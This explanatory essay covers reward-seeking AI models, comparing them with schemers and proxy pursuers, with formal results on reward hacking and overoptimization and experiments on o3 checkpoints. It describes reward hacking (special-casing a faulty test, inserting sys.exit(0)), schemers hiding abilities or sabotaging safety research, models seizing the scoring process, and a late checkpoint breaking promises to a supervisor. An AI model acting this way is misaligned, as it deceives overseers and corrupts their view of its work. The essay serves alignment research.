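# Reward-seeking AI models and the limits of the graders that direct them

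## What a reward seeker is and what it means to steer one

A reward seeker is an AI model that pursues a high score on its current task as an end in itself. The term is used in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Reward seeking is one of several motives a model might acquire in training, and models with different motives can perform equally well in training but behave very differently when circumstances change. Researchers have worried most about models that perform well while hiding a long-term aim. A reward seeker seems manageable by comparison, because its developers assign the score.

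The score comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal parameters so that the kind of behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Ajeya Cotra (2021) puts the number of repetitions in the millions or billions. The score is the reward, and the grader can be a person, a program, another model or a mix of these. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from a reward model, a second model that scores outputs.

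An episode is the set of actions that share one reward. It need not match a conversation or a working session. If a model writes a program and then earns a separate reward for finding the mistakes in it, those are two episodes, while work done over many sessions may share a single reward and so form one episode. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) defines the episode by time, saying it ends at the point beyond which a model can ignore the consequences of its actions without being penalised in training. He warns that developers cannot set this point just by declaring it. They may call an hour's work an episode without noticing that training also rewards effects well past the hour.

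None of this guarantees that a model will want reward. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but it doesn't determine what goals, if any, produce that behaviour. Cotra gives the example of an image classifier that learns to recognise an invented object, the "thneeb", from examples that are all red and all the same shape. Colour and shape fit the examples equally well, and networks tend to go by colour, though most people would go by shape. Carlsmith still thinks it natural to take reward seeking seriously as a hypothesis, because developers can catch many rival goals. For example, a model that has come to value curiosity will lose reward whenever curiosity conflicts with the task, and training will then correct it.

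When Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model as seeking something, they mean that it tends to choose the actions it expects to bring that thing about. They use this description to predict behaviour, and they don't claim that the network contains a part that looks like a desire.

### Four motives, one piece of code

Four kinds of model matter for steering. A reward seeker wants high reward on the current episode as an end in itself. A schemer performs well in training to gain power later for its own aims. A proxy pursuer values something that was correlated with reward in training, such as passing tests, but not reward itself. An intended-goal model tries to do what its developers meant, even when no grader could tell whether it had.

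Suppose developers ask each of the four models for a function that counts the working days between two dates. The grader runs twenty tests and adds a reward model's rating of how readable the code is. All four models submit the same correct, tidy function, but for different reasons. The intended-goal model does so because the developers need a function that works, and the proxy pursuer does so because it wants the tests to pass. The reward seeker wants a high score, and correct code is the surest way to get one. The schemer reasons that a model with good scores is more likely to keep its aims through training and have some power afterwards.

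Suppose one of the twenty tests is wrong because whoever wrote it forgot a public holiday. The intended-goal model leaves its function as it is, reports the faulty test and loses a point. The other three models add a special case so that the test passes. If the developers then credibly announce that the grader will ignore this test, the reward seeker has no more use for the special case, but the proxy pursuer keeps it because it values passing tests. The schemer behaves like the reward seeker here. To tell them apart, developers would need a situation in which a high score now would leave the model with less power later.

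*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, points out that a reward seeker that correctly guesses its grader's preferences will collect full reward, so training cannot penalise its motive. This applies when all twenty tests are sound. A faulty test is worse, because the intended-goal model is then the only one of the four to lose reward.

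Real models are unlikely to be pure reward seekers. Carlsmith expects mixtures, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the setting. A model may follow ordinary habits of helpfulness in chat but think hard about graders when a task resembles its training. They also use the term more broadly than most, calling a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, whether it values reward in itself or as a means to something else. A schemer that behaves well under observation would therefore count. This broad definition suits experiments, which can only record behaviour, but the argument that reward seekers are easy to steer depends on the narrower sense, in which the model values reward in itself.

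### Where the categories come from

Cotra introduced an early version of the scheme through an analogy. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child can devise. Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short run or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. All three types can pass the child's tests. The sycophant corresponds to the reward seeker, and it is dangerous even though it has no hidden agenda. If the child picks a terrible strategy because it sounded good, the sycophant will carry it out faithfully and ruin the company.

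Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made these distinctions more exact in his 2023 report. He uses "training-gaming" for cases where a model understands the process that trains it and deliberately aims to do well by that process. He compares such models to engineers who design widgets. One engineer simply loves good performance reviews, and corresponds to the reward seeker, which Carlsmith calls the "reward-on-the-episode seeker". Another games the reviews to get a raise and buy a nicer house. A schemer is like the second engineer, but its further goal is power. The report is mainly about schemers, and Carlsmith put the chance at about 25 per cent that ordinary training methods would produce one when applied to a goal-directed model advanced enough to understand its own situation.

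Other models do not game the process. If the grader rewards a model for collecting gold coins, the model may develop the goal of getting gold coins, in which case Carlsmith calls it a "training saint". Or it may become a proxy pursuer, with the goal of getting gold things in general, because coins were the only gold things it encountered in training. In a room where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than coins, this second model will take the cupcakes and forgo the reward.

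The training saint is similar to the intended-goal model but not identical. Carlsmith defines it by what the reward process in fact rewards, which may not be what the developers meant to reward. A model devoted to gold coins is a saint in his sense even if its developers chose coins carelessly and wanted something else. The two models differ where graders are fallible, so the comparison in later arguments has to be with a model that pursues what the developers intended.

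In the 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Mallen widens the category of reward seekers to include models that want something close to reward, such as strong reinforcement of each action. The wider category also includes models that want influence in deployment regardless of reward. Mallen calls the whole family "fitness-seekers" and warns that those that want influence in deployment are harder to notice than plain reward seekers.

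### The claim that reward seekers are easier to direct

The claim began as part of an explanation of why schemers are worse. Carlsmith was considering a period in which AI models are roughly as capable as people, cannot yet seize control, and could do a great deal of valuable research if developers could get them to. A misaligned model that responds predictably to incentives would be very useful in such a period.

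Developers know that a reward seeker pursues reward, which they can supply, and it has no reason to wait for a later opportunity. With a schemer, they don't know what to offer or whether it will accept, since it may turn down a good offer today because it expects to have more power later.

A reward seeker's aims also stop at the end of the episode. Carlsmith imagines that no AI could take over, or seize the process that assigns reward, for at least six months. A reward seeker whose episode is shorter than that has no reason to help prepare for either. It would report evidence that other AIs were planning a takeover if doing so would raise its score. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen similarly argues that copies of one model would readily inform on one another, because each cares about its own reward.

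A reward seeker also has no motive to hide what it can do, because it has no long-term plan to protect. In Carlsmith's example, developers ask a model to hack a given computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. The developers may not know how to do this, but they can see whether the banana is there, so a reward seeker that can do it will. A schemer might fail on purpose, to conceal its abilities or to keep a security hole for its own use. It might also sabotage safety research in ways that would help a later takeover. Carlsmith accepts that a reward seeker's research could be poor too, if nobody can check it properly, but he thinks the kind of failure matters. He compares software written to impress a supervisor who knows nothing about programming with software written to embezzle from the company. Such a supervisor may miss the faults in either program, though only the second would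 steal the company's money.

Carlsmith qualifies this. The end of an episode is a less reassuring limit when the episode is long, and developers who want models for long projects may well train them on long episodes. Developers can also lengthen an episode by accident. If they sometimes go back and edit old rewards, a model might learn to care that nobody ever alters the stored number, which would give it a reason to hold on to power indefinitely. Even on a short episode, a reward seeker will take over the scoring process if it gets the chance, so developers must be able to deny it that chance. The difference between reward seekers and schemers may also be smaller in practice, since a schemer that fears discovery might do honest work for a long time.

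This comparison is with schemers, so it doesn't show how a reward seeker compares with an intended-goal model. It is also deduced from the definition of a pure type. Carlsmith calls how reward-focused models would behave in new situations an "extremely messy" question and asks for experiments.

### Two ways to steer

Here, steering a model means changing what it does by changing what the grader rewards or what the model believes the grader rewards. Developers can do this during training or through the prompt.

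During training, developers steer a model by changing the reward. If they want a coding model to document its work, they start giving points for documentation. Any model will shift with enough of this training, but Mallen expects a reward seeker to shift unusually fast. It already wants reward and knows how to write documentation, so it only has to learn that documentation now earns points. A small amount of training with a high-quality reward near the end might be enough to redirect it.

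The alternative is to describe the scoring rule in the model's instructions. This could require no new training examples if the model believes the description. Mallen therefore advises developers to be truthful about rewards, at least in a reserved part of the prompt, and doubts that they could build trust in training and then exploit it with lies, because models that learn from their interactions while in use would probably find out. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) goes further and proposes that developers deliberately cultivate such a motive, a drive to score well by whatever criteria the user describes, together with a readiness to believe the developers about the score.

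Both methods face a problem once training ends, because there may then be no reward to seek. Mallen admits that it is uncertain how a reward seeker would then behave. Developers might keep training it while it is in use, or it might act as though it were still in training. Mallen and Shlegeris think it somewhat likely that such models would keep following local incentives, so they tentatively call the wider family "more controllable". Other people can also exploit this trait. A model that will do what its developers ask for the sake of a score may do what an intruder asks if the intruder makes a convincing offer.

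Steering by reward also depends on how well the reward matches the purpose. It can fail to match in two ways, which writers often confuse. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of an objective while missing its purpose. Cotra imagines a journalism model that earns approval when many people read its articles, so it starts inventing outrageous stories. The count of readers is accurate, but the developers asked for the wrong thing. Reward hacking means getting high reward through a flaw in the reward signal instead of doing the task as meant. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that cannot get its Python program to pass the tests, so it inserts the command sys.exit(0), which stops the program at once and reports success. A carelessly built grader then records a pass, even though the code does nothing.

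Neither kind of behaviour proves that a model is a reward seeker. The model may use the exit command out of habit, because the trick worked in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that people often fail to separate what a model does from why it does it. The difference matters for steering, because a new scoring rule in the prompt that gives no reward for cheating should stop a reward seeker from cheating but may not stop a model that cheats out of habit.

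Developers can fix the exit trick once someone reads the code. The invented news stories take more work to uncover, and on some tasks even a diligent expert could not tell whether the result is good. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-motivated model to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer as long as obedience looks like the best way to get fed. Hunger no longer makes the dog helpful when it is out of the trainer's sight or near a spilled bag of food. Carlsmith recommended reward seekers in particular for work that people can check, but left open how much of alignment research fits that description. Can developers who control the reward still direct the model when the grader cannot judge its work?

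## Why a flaw in the reward becomes a flaw in the work

Rewards let developers control the work only to the extent that high-scoring work is also good work. Redwood Research writes that with pure reward seekers, "you get exactly what you measure". The general point is known as Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who raised the point in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

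Applied to a reward seeker, the argument has four steps:

1. The model does whatever it expects to score highest.
2. The score departs in places from what the developers want.
3. A capable model finds those places.
4. The model's work is therefore good only where the score tracks quality.

Suppose a model has to forecast a town's demand for water in thirty years. The grader cannot wait that long, so she marks the forecast on its arithmetic, its sources and the clarity of its explanations. A reward seeker will get all of these right. It may matter more whether the town's largest employer is likely to leave, but the model has a reason to check only if the grader would notice the omission.

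A pure reward seeker by definition aims for the highest expected score, but its expectations may be wrong. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an essay criticising a proposal by the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, points out that many reinforcement-learning systems choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the real reward in unfamiliar situations. The essay compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would feel rewarding, but they act on their learned judgement against it. A reward seeker that misjudges its grader may overlook a flaw it could have used, or try a trick that the grader catches. Further training on the same task tends to correct such mistakes by bringing the model's estimates closer to the actual score, including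 any flaws in how the grader assigns it.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Scores that depart from their purpose are easy to think of. The same essay imagines a user who asks for help getting fit, and a reward that depends on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the model could get a higher reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. A developer who thought of this could prevent it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal mathematical treatment of whether a score can ever be free of such flaws.

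They compare a true reward, which expresses what the developers want, with a proxy, which is what the model receives. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that a model following policy π can expect. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′).

When a model moves from policy π′ to policy π, its score rises but its work gets worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

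"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy reward that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because the robot can never raise its score by leaving the house dirtier. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores small differences in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner and the proxy gives one point for each, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone, worth 3. If the kitchen were worth 2, the same proxy would be unhackable.

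Safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a model can make any action slightly more or less likely, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The only exception is when the true reward is itself the same for every policy. The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. The two rewards are therefore like two slopes laid over the same map. Unless both slopes point the same way, some step leads up one and down the other.

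When the model can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy exists under certain conditions. Skalse and colleagues proved this, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the conditions. If one plots each policy by how often it takes each action, the points must not all lie on a single line. A reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so along a line it can only rise, fall or stay level. Any proxy would then rank the policies exactly as the true reward does, in the reverse order, or all equally. The 2026 paper also derives the result for continuous behaviour from a broader theory that covers agents planning with an inaccurate picture of their surroundings.

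These theorems make it very likely that any realistic score departs from the developers' wishes somewhere, but they don't show how much harm follows. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. For example, a model learning to wash dishes would earn no reward for solving climate change, but that makes little difference in practice. Later work has used a threshold instead. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that the rewards its method produces meet this weaker standard.

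### Repeating old flaws and searching for new ones

A flawed reward damages any model, whatever its motive. If a grader gives marks for citations without opening them, training pushes every model towards padding its reference list. Developers cannot avoid this just by preferring an intended-goal model. Such a model loses reward where the grader is wrong, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* warns that training then works against the intended motive.

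The objection is right about training, but models with different motives respond differently to a flaw afterwards. Suppose a proxy pursuer and a reward seeker were both trained by a grader that gave marks for citations without opening them, and both learned to pad their references. They now forecast the town's water demand for a new grader, who ignores citations but is impressed by precise numbers. The proxy pursuer pads its references again and gains nothing. The reward seeker works out what will impress this grader and predicts 41.3 million litres a day, though an honest forecast would be a range from 30 to 60 million. It can do this without having practised the trick in training. Redwood Research therefore treats new kinds of hack as a sign that a model is planning and actively looking for ways to score well.

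However, once developers notice the padding and announce that it will lower the score, the reward seeker stops padding and the proxy pursuer does not, as with the faulty test for working days. A reward seeker is therefore worse than a proxy pursuer when nobody has noticed a flaw, but better when developers know about it. This tradeoff is a good one on tasks that are easy to check, because developers can find bad work and stop rewarding it. On tasks that are hard to check, a flaw may stay hidden for a long time, and developers can't announce that a trick will no longer be rewarded until they know about it.

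Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect training to favour models that search for flaws. When a model has no ready habit for an environment but can predict what would score well, training strengthens whatever general motive leads it to act on that prediction. Varied training should therefore favour reward seeking or scheming over a collection of narrow habits. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, though, one habit for each may be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris also think that many current models finish training without learning some hacks that would have raised their reward, because they never happened to try them. The claim that any capable model will find the flaws is therefore too strong. It fits models that reason about their graders, and experiments are needed to show how far trained models do so.

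Developers already deal with flaws by trial and error. They train a model, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and predicts that it will work well until models can foresee the developers' corrections and plan around them. A reward seeker with a short episode has little reason to make such plans. But even when the model makes no such plans, the loop depends on someone noticing that the work is bad.

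### What a noisy score selects

How much quality does an imperfect score cost? The simplest case to calculate is a model that writes n drafts and submits the one with the highest score. Each draft has a true value V, and its score is

S = V + X,

where X is the grader's error. Let V follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let X also be normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and independent of V.

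The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of S is 1 + σ². Value contributes a share 1/(1 + σ²) of this variance. For normal variables, the expected value of a draft is the same share of its score:

expected V, given S = s, is s / (1 + σ²).

Write m(n) for the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of n scores then averages m(n) × √(1 + σ²). Multiplying this by the share due to value gives the expected value of the winning draft:

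m(n) / √(1 + σ²).

For a thousand drafts m(n) is about 3.24. (The usual shortcut, √(2 ln n), is accurate only for very large n and gives 3.72 here.)

| Standard deviation of the error | Average score of the winning draft | Average true value of the winning draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 10.25 | 1.03 |

A draft picked at random has an average value of 0, so even the very noisy grader in the last row does better than chance. But nine-tenths of its winning score is error, and developers who took the score as the draft's true value would think the work ten times as good as it is. Generating more drafts helps only slowly, and with this grader even a million would raise the winner's value only to about 1.54.

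Noise of this kind weakens steering, but more search never makes the work worse. The calculation assumes, though, that very large errors are extremely rare and that errors are unrelated to quality.

### Rare large errors, and errors that depend on quality

Suppose the grader is exactly right about 99 drafts in 100, but the remaining one triggers a bug that adds a large bonus to its score. The bonuses vary so widely in size that quality makes no difference to which of the affected drafts scores highest. With ten drafts, there is a 90 per cent chance that none triggers the bug, and the expected value of the top-scoring draft is about 1.39. With a hundred drafts, that chance drops to 37 per cent and the expected value to 0.92. With a thousand, at least one draft almost certainly triggers the bug, and the top-scoring draft is on average no better than one picked at random. The expected value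 is highest at around 25 drafts, and choosing from more than that makes the work worse.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a model optimises a score with heavy-tailed errors. Suppose we keep only the drafts that score above a threshold, and then raise the threshold. If the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of value, the average value of the drafts we keep falls back to the average of all drafts, because we end up selecting for large errors instead of value. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the drafts we keep rises without limit.

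A common safeguard fails when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. Developers often penalise a model in training for moving too far from the model they started with. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed error, a model can reach an arbitrarily high expected reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original. Such a model behaves almost exactly as before, but occasionally produces an output whose reward is enormously inflated by error. These outputs are rare enough to add very little to the KL divergence, even though they greatly raise the average reward.

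Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and also searched directly for strings with unusually high scores. The results mostly suggested light tails. The high-scoring strings were so improbable that a model would have had to move very far from its starting point for almost no gain. But the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, and other sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, as trading profits are known to be.

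Light tails in the grader's error offer no protection if the error depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error has a standard deviation of 2 for middling drafts, those with values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The grader is right on average at every level of quality. But a very high score almost always belongs to a middling draft with a lucky error, because an accurately graded draft would have to be extraordinary to match it. Kwa and colleagues state that the average value of drafts scoring above a threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, the top of the middling range, but they are still right that raising the threshold eventually stops improving the work.

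### Curves from over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements come from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a model optimises an imperfect score. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

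They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling the model writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, as in the calculation above, and the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL, the gold reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects the initial gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

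Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

Independent normal noise cannot fully explain the fall in gold reward, because under such noise the curve would never turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy being unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. After finding light tails in the reward models they tested, Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the answers with the largest errors tend to be bad.

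Gao and colleagues found that a language model with six billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and that its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. This seems to count against the idea that more capable models find more flaws. But the researchers note that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that can. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a reward seeker that reasons about its grader. It also did not measure any gap between the judge's labels and what people really want, such as the one caused by human labellers' preference for answers that only appear right. On hard-to-check tasks, that gap may be larger than the one between the proxy and the judge.

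Later work has extended the curves in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Removing the reward model thus doesn't remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply something that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly, the effect of the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL that developers allow, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

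√min(ln M, K).

Developers should therefore let K grow in step with ln M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Improving grading this way takes far more data. By the formula alone, if K is large enough not to matter, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found a close fit, though for the smallest proxies ln M fit about as well as its square root. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact form. Their judge was again a reward model, so nobody has yet tested the law on human preferences.

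*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a more extreme version of the rise and fall. It sets out conditions under which a very capable agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect reward for outcomes will tend to bring about a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe and an agent of limited ability can do valuable work. A superintelligent robot with the wrong objective can change the world far more than an untrained one that only falls over. The argument assumes the objective stays fixed. Developers steering a reward seeker can change its objective, so the argument applies to them mainly when they don't realise in time that a change is needed.

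### Ten hours of work

So far the grader's errors have fallen on the drafts by chance, and the model has only picked among the drafts. A model can also create errors in its own favour by spending effort on how its work looks. Economists studied this problem in human employment long before it arose in AI. The standard treatment, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), considers a worker whose job has several parts, some easier to measure than others. Paying for measured results encourages hard work, but it also directs the worker's attention toward the parts that are measured. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and workers paid by the piece may neglect quality or mistreat their machines. Rewarding measured results can also tempt people to cheat. The paper mentions a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989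 giving her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

Suppose the model has ten hours for its water forecast. An hour of real work adds 1 to the forecast's quality and c to its score. An hour of presentation adds 0.4 to the score and nothing to quality. If the model does x hours of real work, its score is

cx + 0.4(10 − x) = 4 + (c − 0.4)x.

A reward seeker does ten hours of real work when c is above 0.4, because every hour raises the total, and none when c is below 0.4.

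| Score from an hour of real work (c) | Hours of real work | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.41 | 10 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Between the last two rows, quality drops from ten to zero while the score changes by only a tenth of a point, so developers who watched only the score would hardly notice. An intended-goal model would do ten hours of real work in every row, and would still do so if c were zero.

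The row for c = 0.5 shows that the original argument is too strong. The grader misses half the value of real work, yet the reward seeker still spends all its time on real work. A score that measures quality poorly can still direct the model well, provided that an extra hour of real work raises the score more than an extra hour of anything else. Hard-to-check tasks are dangerous because real work adds little to the score, while making the work look good may add as much as it does on easier-to-check tasks.

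The model also has to act on what it expects the grader to check. Redwood Research thinks a reward seeker would typically guess at the possible checks and try to do well across them. Even an occasional thorough check would then raise the expected reward for real work, provided someone knows how to carry it out.

The switch is sudden here because each hour spent on a given activity earns the same number of points. If the points from each activity grow instead with the square root of the hours spent on it, the model earns the most by spending 10c²/(c² + 0.16) hours on real work. This is 8.6 hours when c is 1, five when it is 0.4, two when it is 0.2 and about 35 minutes when it is 0.1. The decline is gradual, and the model spends some time on presentation even when the grader values real work fully.

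Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when important parts of a job are hard to measure, the best contract may be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on measured performance. This makes sense for a teacher who would teach reasonably well without a bonus. It doesn't carry over directly to a pure reward seeker, which has no reason to do real work if it earns the same reward either way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a more general lesson for AI, that rewarding the part of a task that is easy to measure can worsen performance on the rest. For example, a designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is really two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room.

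Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this lesson into a theorem about AI models. They assume that a model has limited effort, that effort on each aspect of quality brings diminishing returns, and that the grader covers only some aspects. Under these assumptions, an optimised model never puts too much effort into the unchecked aspects and usually puts in too little, which lowers the overall value of its work. They argue that the problem grows as models acquire tools, because every pair of tools that interact adds another aspect to check. Ten tools that all interact would give at least 55 aspects, and twenty would give at least 210. Unless the effort spent on checking grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of aspects that the grader covers shrinks towards zero. But this share only counts aspects, and many of the unchecked ones may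 matter little.

The most useful part of Wang and Huang's model for comparing motives is λ, which measures how far an AI model's behaviour follows the score instead of the developers' real aim. A pure reward seeker has λ = 1 and an intended-goal model has λ = 0. In the linear version of the ten-hour example, an hour of real work is worth λc + (1 − λ) to the AI model, and an hour of presentation is worth 0.4λ. Even if the grader gives no credit for real work (c = 0), the AI model will do ten hours of it as long as λ is below about 0.71. A fairly modest concern for quality is enough in this case, but a pure reward seeker has none. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing an AI model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

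## Experiments on models that learn what their graders reward

Ordinary behaviour reveals little about λ, because a reward seeker and an intended-goal model act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether the model's behaviour changed too.

Experiments can test for reward seeking by stating the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models become suspicious. One model sided with users against the grader because it thought graders would reward that choice. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Reading a model's reasoning can also miss reward seeking. On tasks designed to bring it out, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please the grader in 39 to 42 per cent,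 so they must sometimes have done so without mentioning a grader.

Højmark and colleagues instead trained the belief into the model. They used synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and textbooks that all treat some claim as true. The model then tends to treat the claim as background knowledge.

### Teaching a model two conflicting preferences

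A typical test goes as follows:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds lists with a "comprehension", a compact one-line form, instead of a loop.
2. A language model breaks this description into separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents of many kinds.
3. The researchers produce a matching set of documents about a second party, such as the users of coding assistants, who prefer loops.
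4. They train one copy of the model on both sets.
5. They train a second copy on the reverse, with a grader that prefers loops and users who prefer comprehensions.
6. Both copies write code for the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, because a model might otherwise just imitate the behaviour it had read about.

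The test includes a second party because an earlier version failed without one. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favours comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help its users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users also like that style. It can't assume this if it has also learned that users want the opposite.

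Let R be the share of programs that use comprehensions. The score is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

A model that always follows the grader scores +100 percentage points, one that always follows users scores −100, and one that ignores both scores 0. For their main comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting, because a style already present in nearly every program has little room to become more common. On this scale, a rise from 95 to 98 per cent counts for more than twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60.

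To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method always identified the party each version had been trained to please. The grader-pleasing version showed a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers note that the original model already favoured the grader and that training had been least effective for this version. Its gaps did shift towards users compared with the original model's. The method therefore seems more reliable for detecting a change in a model than for determining whom the model ultimately tries to please.

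### The grader's growing influence on o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints of o3, which are copies that OpenAI saved at different points in one training run. That run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The four parties in these tests were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. The researchers trained one model for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions of conflict, which made 36 models per checkpoint. They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

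The average gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, which suggests the later checkpoints weren't just better at absorbing documents or more obedient to everyone. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less certain on some other tasks, including a set of realistic programming exercises. The researchers don't know why, though the models may have recalled the documents less often on those tasks.

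Choosing between loops and comprehensions is harmless, so a further experiment tested a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing no matter what and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps these preferences. The model then has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it needs to complete its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise, and also gives the gap in log-odds.

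| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

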